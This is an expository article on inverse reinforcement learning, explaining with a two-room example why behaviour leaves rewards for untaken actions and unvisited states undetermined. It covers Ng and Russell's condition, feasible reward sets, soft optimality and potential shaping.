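# What inverse reinforcement learning reveals about rewards in unvisited states and untaken actions

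## The problem of inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward, a numerical score for what happens, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Russell (1998) posed the inverse problem for machine learning in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman had already asked in 1964 whether someone who observes an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the cost it minimises, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts. Economists independently developed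 nearly the same mathematics under the name dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the two literatures together.

People who want to infer a reward from behaviour usually have only a log of decisions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes a marketing analyst who has customers' purchase histories and coupon redemptions and wants to predict how they will respond to a new offer. A health economist may want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, but have only their treatment decisions. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference function with 360 million parameters. Recommendations from it improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

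The central difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any observed behaviour. Less trivial rewards can match on everything the agent did but differ on options it never took or never had.

### States, actions and values

Most work on IRL models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and transition probabilities, which specify how likely each next state is after the agent acts. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function r(s,a) assigns a number to taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t. The agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each action in each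 state.

A simple example is a world with two rooms, A and B. In room A, the agent can "stay", which keeps it in A, or "cross", which takes it to B. In room B, it can "return", which takes it back to A, or "use" a device, which keeps it in B. Nothing is random, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. There are four rewards to infer, one for each action.

The value V(s) is the highest discounted total reward that an agent can collect, on average, from state s onwards. Q(s,a) is the highest average total it can collect if it takes action a first, so Q(s,a) equals r(s,a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. In the two rooms, Q(A,cross) = r(A,cross) + 0.5·V(B). If staying gives a reward of 1 each time, then staying for ever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. In every state, an optimal agent picks an action with the highest Q.

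The inverse problem is hard because Q depends on later states. A choice reflects both the immediate reward and the value of the states it may lead to, and Cao and colleagues regard separating the two as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) states the problem formally. The observer knows the MDP except for its reward, and has either the demonstrator's policy or a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). Most papers call the demonstrator the "expert". The task is to find the reward that best explains the policy or trajectories. This requires a model of behaviour, which is an assumed rule for how a reward leads to a policy. One such rule is exact optimality. Another is soft optimality, under which the agent also values randomness in its choices, with a weight λ, and so takes every available action at least occasionally.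 The feasible reward set contains all the rewards that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed rule.

### Why people want the reward and not only the policy

An observer who only needs to copy the behaviour does not have to infer the reward. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy directly to the recorded state-action pairs, without access to the environment.

Russell's argument for inferring the reward, as Arora and Doshi report it, is that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the transitions, is likely to make a learned policy unusable. The reward stays the same, so the agent can use it to make a new plan. In the two-room example, the policy "stay when in A" doesn't cover an agent that starts in B, but an agent that knew all four rewards could work out what to do there. *Learning from humans*, in The Gradient, quotes Ng and Russell's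 description of the reward as the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

Economists call a version of this argument the Lucas critique, and Cao and colleagues cite it as their reason for wanting the specific reward an agent faces rather than any reward that fits its behaviour. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that econometric models consist of people's optimal decision rules, which change when the conditions people face change. A new government policy therefore alters the regularities a forecaster would use to predict its effects. The remedy is to estimate people's preferences, which the policy does not change, and derive the new decision rules from them.

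Rawat and Rust illustrate the remedy with Danish car taxes. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that researchers cannot see the effect of a cut directly in past data. Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the high tax and then computed what the same consumers would do under other rates. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel makes most citizens better off, increases revenue from cars and cuts carbon dioxide emissions. These computed outcomes are reliable only if the estimated preferences are correct. Rawat and Rust note that where a government has varied a tax often enough, a purely statistical model of behaviour can sometimes predict the effect of a change without inferring preferences.

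Russell's and Lucas's arguments share a gap, because both concern the agent's true reward and an observer has only an inferred one. Arora and Doshi write that a learned reward probably needs only to be extended to whatever new states the learner meets, but the demonstrator may have supplied no evidence for that extension. Using an inferred reward in an environment other than the observed one is called transfer. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that because the reward behind an optimal policy is not unique, it is unclear whether a learned reward will lead to the right behaviour under new transition laws. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the aim of IRL in terms of transfer.

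### Untaken actions, unvisited states and small samples

Suppose a demonstrator starts in room A and an observer sees it stay every time. The record lacks both the states the demonstrator never visited and the actions it never took, which are different kinds of missing information.

"Cross" is an untaken action because the demonstrator could have crossed but did not. This is some evidence about the reward, since crossing cannot have been better than staying if the demonstrator acted optimally. The inference holds only if the observer understands the demonstrator's situation correctly. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) stresses in a review of travel behaviour that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the options and information people had. If the door between the rooms was locked and the observer did not know it, the demonstrator's staying carries no information about the reward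 for crossing, and the observer will mistake the effect of the lock for a dislike of room B.

Room B is an unvisited state. The demonstrator never chose between "return" and "use" there, so the observer has no choice to interpret. In a proof, Cao and colleagues treat it as obvious that nobody can identify the rewards of a state the agent cannot reach, because the observer gets no information about actions in it. Room B differs slightly because the demonstrator could have reached it and declined to. Whatever the observer can learn about B from that refusal to cross, they can learn only through V(B).

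Much of the theory assumes that there are no unvisited states. Theorems that start from a known policy usually assume it is known in every state, so the observer already knows what the demonstrator would do in B. Ng and Russell treated this case separately from the one they called more realistic, in which the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. Cao and colleagues justify assuming the whole policy on the grounds that if the agent occasionally takes every action and can get from any state to any other, a long enough record will contain every state and every action. In the two rooms, the agent can get from either state to the other, but the demonstrator has only been observed to take the action "stay", so its record never includes B.

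Having too few observations is a separate problem, and more observation solves it. Cao and colleagues estimate a policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state, and the estimate converges on the true policy as visits accumulate. In a short record, an action that the agent rarely takes can look like one it never takes. An agent that crosses on one visit in a hundred has about a 37% chance of never crossing in a hundred visits. A longer record would distinguish the two cases. But if the agent never crosses, no number of further observations in room A will show what it would do in room B.

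Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for rewards built as weighted sums of known features, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. The proof doesn't assume that the demonstrations cover all states evenly. But they measure the error on a scale set by the curvature of the fitting objective. Where a change in the weights makes no difference to the fit, the objective is flat, and an error of any size counts as zero. The guarantee is therefore strong for the part of the reward that affects the observed behaviour, but it doesn't limit the error in the rest.

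### What "identified" can mean

Identification concerns what an observer could learn with unlimited data. Rawat and Rust frame it as a question of invertibility. A reward, a discount factor and a set of transition probabilities together produce a policy, and the question is whether one can work backwards from the policy to a single answer. The reward can be identified to several degrees, and claims about IRL are easy to misread unless the degree is clear.

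In the two-room example, each row of the table is a different reward, but an optimal agent behaves the same way under all four. It stays when in A and returns to A when in B.

| Reward | stay | cross | return | use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original plus 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Original times 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original after potential shaping | 1 | 2 | −4 | −2 |

Exact identification would single out the first row. Behaviour alone cannot achieve this, since adding the same number to every reward raises the value of every plan equally and changes no choice. Cao and colleagues conclude that the reward can be identified at best up to a constant unless the agent's reward or value is directly observed in at least one state. For most purposes that is good enough, because predictions depend on the differences between rewards. But *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*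 points out that adding a constant is harmless only if the agent cannot affect how long the process lasts. Suppose the agent in room A has an extra action that gives zero reward and ends the process. Under the original reward it would stay, for a total of 2. If 5 is subtracted from every reward, staying forever is worth −8 and leaving is worth −5, so the agent leaves.

Identification up to scale also allows the third row, multiplying all rewards by a positive number. An exactly optimal agent's behaviour depends only on which plan is best, and the multiplication preserves the order of plans. Unless the observer also scales λ by the same factor, the multiplication changes a soft-optimal agent's behaviour, because larger differences in reward make its choices less random.

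The last row comes from potential shaping, which adds γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state, s' is the next state and E is the expected value. The table uses Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4. Crossing adds 0.5 × 4 = 2, but each later step that stays in B or leaves it reduces the reward, which cancels the gain. Over any endless path, the additions cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which the agent cannot change, so its choices stay the same.

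In this environment, every reward in the table leads the agent to stay in A. Suppose the door jams, so that an agent that tries to cross collects the reward for crossing but remains in A. Under the first three rows, the agent still stays. Under the last, it pushes at the door forever, because it collects 2 each time without the later losses that would offset this gain. Rawat and Rust make the general point that rewards that are indistinguishable under one set of transition probabilities can imply different behaviour under another. A reward known only up to potential shaping is therefore adequate for imitation but unsafe for the purpose that Russell and Lucas had in mind.

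The weakest grade is identification as a set, which econometricians call partial identification. The observer knows only that the reward lies somewhere in the feasible set. Researchers often select one member by convention, for instance by fixing the reward of one action in each state. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) describes such a normalisation as a way to pick a unique representative from rewards that fit equally well. The result looks like a point estimate, but its precision comes from the convention rather than the data. A set can still be informative if it constrains the quantity that matters, for example if every reward function in it assigns "use" a reward below some number.

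The demonstrator in room A has never been in B, so none of its choices bears directly on r(B,use). But it turned down the only way into B, and the value of entering includes any reward it could have earned by using what was there. How far this refusal limits r(B,use) depends on the penalty for crossing, which the observer also hasn't seen. The inequalities that Ng and Russell derived in 2000 make this dependence exact.

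## What optimal behaviour says about options not chosen

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first asked which rewards make a given policy optimal. They made the reward depend only on the state, so an agent in room A collects R(A) whether it stays or crosses. They also assumed that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's policy in every state. Under these assumptions, some short algebra gives an exact test of whether a reward makes the policy optimal.

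### Ng and Russell's condition

Let a1 be the demonstrator's action in each state and a2 the other action. If a1 is "stay" in A and "return" in B, then a2 is "cross" in A and "use" in B. For each action a, P_a is a table with one row per state, giving the probability of each next state after a. R and V are columns listing each state's reward and value.

An agent that follows the demonstrator's policy collects the reward of its current state and then the discounted value of the next one, so V = R + γP_a1 V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. Its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ by an agent that starts in state s.

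The policy is optimal if a1 has the highest Q in every state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out this step of the proof. R(s) contributes the same amount to the Q of every action, so it drops out of the comparison. What remains is that P_a1 V must be at least as large as P_a V, in every state and for every other action a. Substituting the expression for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

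(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The factor multiplying R is the difference in expected discounted future visits between an agent that takes a1 now and one that takes a now, when both follow the demonstrator's policy afterwards. In the two-room example, an agent that stays can expect two discounted visits to A from the next step onwards, since 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. An agent that crosses and then returns can expect one discounted visit to B and one to A. Staying therefore adds one visit to A and removes one from B, so the condition becomes R(A) − R(B) ≥ 0. The row for room B gives the same inequality.

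An observer who knows the whole policy learns only that R(A) is at least as large as R(B). If R(A) is 1, R(B) could be 0.99 or −1,000.

The zero reward always passes the test, because setting R = 0 makes the left side zero for any transition probabilities and any policy. Any constant reward passes too. For this reason, *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) treats finding one fitting reward as trivial and aims to find the whole set of fitting rewards.

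### Choosing a reward with a linear programme

Ng and Russell used a linear programme to choose a single reward. The programme maximises a linear objective subject to the linear inequalities from their condition. The objective is the sum, over all states, of the margin by which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action, minus a penalty proportional to the total absolute size of the rewards. According to The Gradient, the margin favours rewards that clearly separate the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives, while the penalty favours simple rewards that are zero in most states. The programme needs a cap on the size of each reward, because multiplying a fitting reward by ten also multiplies its margin by ten.

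In the two rooms, the margin is 0.5 × (R(A) − R(B)) in each room, so the total is R(A) − R(B). Suppose the observer caps rewards at 1 in absolute size and multiplies the penalty by a coefficient c. The programme then maximises

R(A) − R(B) − c(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

If c is below 1, the solution is R(A) = 1 and R(B) = −1. If c is above 1, the solution is the zero reward. The demonstrator behaves the same way in both cases. Its true rewards might be 1 for room A and 0.9 for room B, but an observer who sets c to 0.5 will report that it dislikes B as much as it likes A.

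The programme therefore chooses among rewards that fit the behaviour, without discovering which one the agent has. Ng and Russell acknowledged this, calling their criteria "natural heuristics" for removing the ambiguity. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) presents a version that adds up the margins over all the other actions instead of using only the next-best one. With three or more actions, the two versions can pick different rewards for the same demonstrator. Both tend to make whatever the demonstrator declined look as bad as the cap permits, because that is the easiest way to increase the margin. An observer who forgot this could mistake the −1 for evidence of a strong aversion to room B.

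More recent methods have the same difficulty. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) require all rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which excludes the zero reward. These constraints still allow the reward that gives every state and action the same amount, and they note that a solver may return such a reward depending on its objective or how it breaks ties.

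### All the rewards that fit

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, studied the feasible reward set as a whole and put off the choice of a member. Their rewards may depend on the action as well as the state, so crossing can have a cost of its own. They prove that a reward makes the demonstrator's policy optimal exactly when one can write it as

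r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] − ζ(s,a),

where V is any function of the state, ζ(s,a) is zero for every action the demonstrator plays, and ζ(s,a) can be any number from zero upwards for an untaken action.

The formula follows from the definition of Q. If the policy is optimal, any action it takes has a Q equal to V(s), the value of the state. An untaken action has a Q no higher than V(s), and ζ(s,a) is the shortfall, so Q(s,a) = V(s) − ζ(s,a). Since Q(s,a) is also r(s,a) + γE[V(s')], subtracting γE[V(s')] gives the formula. Conversely, we can choose any V and any non-negative ζ, and the formula gives a reward under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal.

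The terms V(s) − γE[V(s')] are potential shaping applied to the zero reward, with Φ = −V. On their own, they make all actions in a state equally good, so the agent's preferences between actions come entirely from ζ(s,a), which is what the agent would lose by taking an untaken action once and then returning to its usual policy.

The original reward from the two-room table, with 1 for staying and 0 for everything else, has V(A) = 2 and V(B) = 1. Crossing once and coming back lowers the agent's return by ζ(A,cross) = 1.5, and using the device once lowers it by ζ(B,use) = 0.5. Adding 5 to every reward changes V but not ζ, as does the potential shaping in the table's last row. Multiplying the rewards by 3 triples both V and ζ. The feasible set also contains rewards that none of these operations can produce. For example, raising ζ(A,cross) to 100 lowers r(A,cross) from 0 to −98.5 without changing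 any other reward or the agent's behaviour.

The observer has learned little about the rewards. The two rooms have four rewards, and the formula has four free numbers: V(A), V(B), ζ(A,cross) and ζ(B,use). If ζ could be negative, the formula would produce every possible table of four rewards exactly once. Optimal behaviour rules out only the tables in which at least one ζ is negative. With n states, k actions and one played action per state, a complete policy gives the observer n(k − 1) inequalities and no equations.

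To predict how an agent will respond to new conditions, an observer often needs to know the size of ζ. Suppose the agent receives an extra reward of 2 each time it crosses. Under the original reward, crossing was worse by 1.5, so the agent starts to cross. If ζ(A,cross) is 100, it stays where it is. Metelli and colleagues note that an observer who sees an agent play an action can conclude that the action is optimal, but cannot judge how much worse the others are. To prove anything about transfer, they have to assume that every reward that fits in the observed environment also fits in the new one, which is false in the jammed-door case. They consider this assumption unavoidable when the observer has no information about what is optimal in the new environment.

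If the agent is exactly optimal, how often it plays an action tells the observer nothing more than whether it ever plays that action. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the same formula for tasks with a fixed number of steps, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the formula depends only on whether the demonstrator plays an action at all. An optimal agent mixes two actions only if they are equally good, so ζ(A,cross) must be zero whether the agent crosses on one visit in a hundred or on half of them. The observer then has an equation instead of an inequality, which is much more informative but also makes the inference fragile, because an agent that crosses once by mistake will appear to be indifferent between the rooms.

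Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli also prove that the feasible set moves only slightly when the observer's estimate of the transition probabilities is slightly wrong. But if the observer admits only rewards that give the demonstrator's action some minimum margin over the others, even a tiny error can shift the set by a fixed amount.

### Optimal everywhere, or only from the start

So far, a fitting reward has had to make the demonstrator's policy optimal in every state. An observer with only a recording cannot apply that test to unvisited states such as room B. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) therefore distinguishes two definitions of feasibility.

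A reward makes the demonstrator *optimal everywhere* if the demonstrator's action is the best one in every state, including states it never reaches. Most earlier work on the feasible set uses this definition. A reward makes the demonstrator *optimal from the start* if no other policy collects more reward, on average, from the demonstrator's starting states. Every reward that meets the first definition also meets the second. The converse holds only if the demonstrator visits every state, so when some states are unvisited, the set of rewards that meet the second definition is generally larger.

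Theorem 3.1 of their paper turns "optimal from the start" into a test on visited states, for deterministic demonstrators and a fixed number of steps. A reward passes if, in each visited state, the demonstrator's action is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent would go on to do in unvisited states. That later behaviour can change the value of an alternative such as crossing, but not the value of the demonstrator's own action, which never leads to an unvisited state. The test must hold even if the agent would behave in the best possible way in room B, because a demonstrator that could have gained by crossing and then behaving well there was not collecting the most reward it could.

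The observer therefore doesn't need to know the demonstrator's actual policy in room B, and a reward that contradicts that policy can still count as feasible. Lazzati and colleagues regard the contradiction as harmless because an agent trained on such a reward copies the demonstrator in the visited states and never reaches the states where it might act differently.

This is correct for an agent that starts where the demonstrator started, in the same environment, but it doesn't establish what the agent would do if it started in room B. For that question, the larger set describes the observer's knowledge more accurately because it assumes nothing about unobserved behaviour. It still requires the observer to know where each untaken action leads, which recorded data may not show.

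The formula with V and ζ needs only a small change to cover this definition. Kim and colleagues use linear programming theory to describe the "from the start" set, and in the notation used here, their description requires ζ to be zero only for the state-action pairs that the demonstrator reaches. In room B, both "return" and "use" can therefore have a positive ζ. V(B) is then only an upper bound on the reward an agent could collect from B, and no longer the value of being there.

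Lazzati and colleagues mention a reward that always fits the demonstrator's behaviour. It gives 0 for each action the demonstrator takes and −1 for everything else. In the two rooms, an observer who has seen only "stay" would put −1 on "cross", "return" and "use". An agent with this reward in B would return to A, because returning gives it −1 once and using the device for ever gives it −2 in total. This definite prediction about an unvisited state comes entirely from the −1s that the observer filled in.

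### What an observer of room A can infer about room B

The demonstrator starts in room A and stays every time. If we set r(A,stay) to 0 as the reference point for the other rewards, staying for ever is worth 0, and the observer can infer that no plan beginning with crossing is worth more than 0.

After crossing, the agent has two basic plans. It can return to A at once and stay there, which is worth r(B,return) from the moment it is in B. Or it can use the device for ever, which is worth 2r(B,use). If it uses the device for a while and then returns, its total is a weighted average of those two amounts, so this can't beat the better of them. Returning in order to cross again doesn't help either if crossing was not worthwhile in the first place. The value of being in B is therefore the larger of the two amounts. The agent reaches B one step later, so this value counts at half, and the observer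 has learned exactly one thing:

r(A,cross) + 0.5·max{r(B,return), 2r(B,use)} ≤ 0.

Many rewards satisfy this inequality. Two of them are enough to show the problem.

| Reward | stay | cross | return | use | Total from crossing | Conduct in room B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly door | 0 | −11 | 0 | 10 | −11 + 0.5 × 20 = −1 | uses the device for ever |
| Bad device | 0 | 0 | −1 | −10 | 0 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 | returns at once |

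Under the costly-door reward, using the device is highly rewarding, but the penalty for crossing into room B outweighs the benefit. Under the bad-device reward, crossing carries no penalty, but the agent does better in A than in B. Both agents therefore stay in A forever, and no recording of their behaviour there could distinguish them. If they were placed in room B, the first would use the device continuously and the second would leave immediately.

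Requiring the demonstrator to be optimal everywhere would rule out one of these rewards, but only because the observer has already assumed, with no support in the record, what the demonstrator would do. Assuming that it would return from B rules out the costly-door reward, and assuming that it would use the device rules out the bad-device reward.

The inequality puts an upper limit on the value of room B but no lower limit. Suppose the observer learns from some other source that the reward for crossing, r(A,cross), is −1. The value of being in B is then at most 2, so r(B,return) is at most 2 and r(B,use) is at most 1. This rules out an agent that strongly wants the device. But r(B,use) could be 0.9, −10 or −1,000 and the agent would still stay in A, so the observer can't tell from its staying whether it is mildly indifferent to B or horrified by it.

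If the observer does not already know r(A,cross), the agent's behaviour does not set even an upper limit on the rewards in room B. For any rewards for "return" and "use", some value of r(A,cross) is low enough to satisfy the inequality. The observer can exclude only combinations, such as a reward of zero for crossing together with a reward of 10 for each use of the device. If rewards depended only on the state, crossing would have no separate reward, but the observer would have to assume this because watching the agent stay cannot establish it.

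A cap on the size of rewards helps the observer only if the agent is patient, because a capped one-off cost then cannot outweigh a large, permanent benefit. Suppose the observer is sure that every reward lies between −10 and 10. With γ = 0.5, a crossing cost of 10 can still cancel the value of using a device worth 10 per use, so the observer cannot rule out any value of r(B,use) in that range. With γ = 0.9, using the device for ever is worth ten times r(B,use), or nine times after discounting for the crossing. A single cost of 10 can cancel this only if r(B,use) is no more than about 1.1. The lower limit on r(B,use) is still the −10 the observer imposed.

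The upper limit also gets weaker as the unvisited state gets harder to reach. If crossing gives a reward of −1 and always succeeds, the value of B is at most 2. If the door opens on only one attempt in a hundred and the agent otherwise remains in A, B's value could be as high as 200, because each attempt has the same penalty but only a 1% chance of getting in. With γ = 0.5, a state ten steps away counts for less than a thousandth of its value when the agent decides whether to set out, so declining to go there is very weak evidence about it. If no route leads from A to a room, the agent's choice in A puts no limit on that room's value.

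A longer recording would not shrink this set. Metelli and colleagues name two ways to learn how much worse the untaken actions are, either by observing the agent in several environments or by assuming that it takes every action with a nonzero probability that depends on Q. Under that assumption, how rarely the agent crosses is evidence of how much it would lose by crossing.

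## Agents that choose every action with some probability

Suppose the demonstrator in room A stays on nine visits out of ten and crosses on the other. If it is soft-optimal, crossing is worse than staying by 2.2λ, where λ is the weight the agent puts on randomness. If it crossed on only one visit in a hundred, the difference would be 4.6λ. For an exactly optimal agent, how often it crosses would add no information beyond the fact that it sometimes does.

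### How a soft-optimal agent chooses

A soft-optimal agent maximises its discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices. Entropy measures how random a choice is. It is the average of −log π(a|s) over the actions, where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. We can therefore think of −λ log π(a|s) as a bonus for taking action a, which is larger the more rarely the agent takes it. In each state, the agent picks the probabilities that maximise

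Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)],

where the sum runs over the actions. Q(s,a) is still the reward for a plus the discounted value of the next state, but that value now includes the entropy bonuses the agent will collect later.

At the maximum, the expression in square brackets is the same for every action. If it were higher for one action than for another, the agent could gain by moving a little probability towards the better one. The average of the expression is V(s), the value of the state, so every action must satisfy Q(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) = V(s). Rearranging gives the policy:

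π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ).

Because the probabilities sum to 1, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). V(s) is slightly more than the highest Q in the state, by at most 0.69λ when there are two actions.

This policy gives every action a positive probability. Cao and colleagues note that a larger λ makes the choice probabilities more even, and that the agent becomes exactly optimal as λ approaches zero. The policy also changes smoothly with the reward, whereas an optimal agent keeps choosing the same action until another becomes better, then switches to it completely.

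The difference Q(s,a) − V(s) is the action's advantage, and the formula makes it equal to λ log π(a|s). When we compare two actions in the same state, V(s) cancels:

Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)).

For the demonstrator in room A, the ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and its logarithm is 2.2. The observer therefore learns the size of the loss from crossing, which they could not learn from an exactly optimal demonstrator.

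The observer learns the loss only in units of λ, so without knowing λ they cannot tell how large the rewards are in absolute terms. Cao and colleagues assume the observer knows λ, and Kang sets it to 1.

An agent can behave this way without valuing randomness. In the economists' version of the model, the agent always takes the action that is best at that moment, but each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. Someone who usually stays in room A may have a reason to cross today that the record does not contain. Kang proves that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) with mean zero and unit scale, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1. No record of states and actions could distinguish the two explanations. But shocks with a differently shaped distribution would generally lead to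 a different formula for the loss from crossing.

### One reward for every value function

Knowing every difference in Q is still not enough to determine the reward, because Q combines the immediate reward with the value of what comes next. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues describes exactly what is missing. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. There is exactly one reward for which a soft-optimal agent follows that policy and has v as its value function:

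r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

At most one reward function r is consistent with a given policy π and value function v. If an agent has value function v, then Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s')]. The advantage Q(s,a) − v(s) must equal λ log π(a|s), so r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s')].

We also have to check that an agent with this reward really has v as its value function. The value function V of a soft-optimal agent satisfies

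V(s) = λ log Σ exp((r(s,a) + γE[V(s')])/λ).

If we substitute the formula for r and try V = v, the terms in γE[v(s')] cancel. The right-hand side becomes λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ). This equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1, so v is a solution.

To show that no other solution exists, Cao and colleagues consider the gap V − v in the states where it is largest and smallest. By the equation, the gap in each state is a kind of average of the gaps in the states that follow, multiplied by γ. The largest gap is therefore at most γ times itself, so it cannot be positive when γ is below 1. By the same reasoning, the smallest gap cannot be negative. The gap is therefore zero everywhere, so V = v and the policy formula gives back π.

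Cao and colleagues also reach this result by counting. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| rewards to find. The policy supplies only |S|(|A| − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves |S| numbers free, which are the values v(s). *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches the same conclusion: for any value function, an observer who has watched one expert can construct a reward that yields it. An exactly optimal agent that plays one action in each state supplies the same number of constraints as a softly optimal one, but they are inequalities instead of equations.

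One of the free numbers is harmless, because adding c to v in every state only adds (1 − γ)c to every reward. In the two rooms, the only free number that matters is how much better it is to be in B than in A.

To see its effect, let λ = 1. In room A, the agent stays with probability 0.9 and crosses with probability 0.1. In room B, it returns or uses the device with probability 0.5 each. The discount factor is still 0.5. The observer has watched the agent in both rooms long enough to know these probabilities exactly. The table gives the rewards for two choices of v.

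| Reward | v(A) | v(B) | stay | cross | return | use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rooms | 0 | 0 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Valuable room B | 0 | 4 | −0.105 | −4.303 | 3.307 | 1.307 |

When v is zero everywhere, each reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. In the second row, the reward for returning is log 0.5 + 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 3.307, and the reward for using the device is log 0.5 + 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.307.

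The agent with the equal-rooms reward seldom crosses because crossing carries a penalty and room B is worth no more than room A. The agent with the other reward gains a great deal from being in room B, but its penalty for crossing is larger by 2, which exactly cancels the discounted benefit of getting there. The two agents therefore always behave identically in both rooms.

In the case where the demonstrator never entered room B, watching it there would have distinguished the reward that penalizes the door from the one that penalizes the device. Here the observer has already watched the agent in B, and can infer from the agent's choices that returning and using the device are equally good once their later consequences are counted, but not how good it is to be in B.

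Many methods settle the question implicitly. In maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used family of algorithms, the observer assumes that the probability of a trajectory rises exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this is like assuming a constant value function, as if the demonstrator ignored the future. An observer who assumes this in the two rooms will report the equal-rooms reward, which reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but the observer assumed from the start that B is no better than A.

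The rewards also depend on how the agent accounts for its own randomness when it plans. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes soft-optimal agents from "Boltzmann-rational" ones. Like a soft-optimal agent, a Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions exponentially more often, but it evaluates each action as though it would behave optimally from the next step on. With the equal-rooms reward, it would cross on about 8% of its visits to A instead of 10%, and in B it would return 57% of the time instead of 50%.

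### The remaining freedom is potential shaping

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add rewards to help an agent learn faster, for instance by rewarding progress towards a goal. Some additions cause problems because they change which behaviour is optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that potential shaping never does this, and that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to leave the optimal behaviour unchanged unless the designer knows more about the environment.

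A designer can use this result to add rewards safely, but it also limits what an observer can infer. Any two rewards that Theorem 1 allows for the same policy share the term λ log π(a|s), so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. This leaves w(s) − γE[w(s')], where w is the difference between the two value functions. This is potential shaping with Φ = −w. The two rewards in the table differ by shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −4.

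Conversely, shaping never changes a soft-optimal policy, because it changes Q by the same amount for every action in a state. Two rewards therefore lead to the same soft-optimal policy in a given environment exactly when they differ by potential shaping. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving this in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice. Soft optimality with a known λ rules out the other reward changes that exact optimality allowed, such as making the reward for an untaken action arbitrarily low.

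The set grows again if the reward may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues show that the observer then learns only the average reward over the possible next states. If the door opens half the time, raising the reward for getting through by 3 and lowering the reward for bumping into the closed door by 3 leaves the average unchanged, so the behaviour stays the same. If a transition never happens, its reward can be any number. In the original two rooms, crossing always succeeds, so the observer learns nothing about the reward for trying to cross but staying in A, as would happen if the door later jammed.

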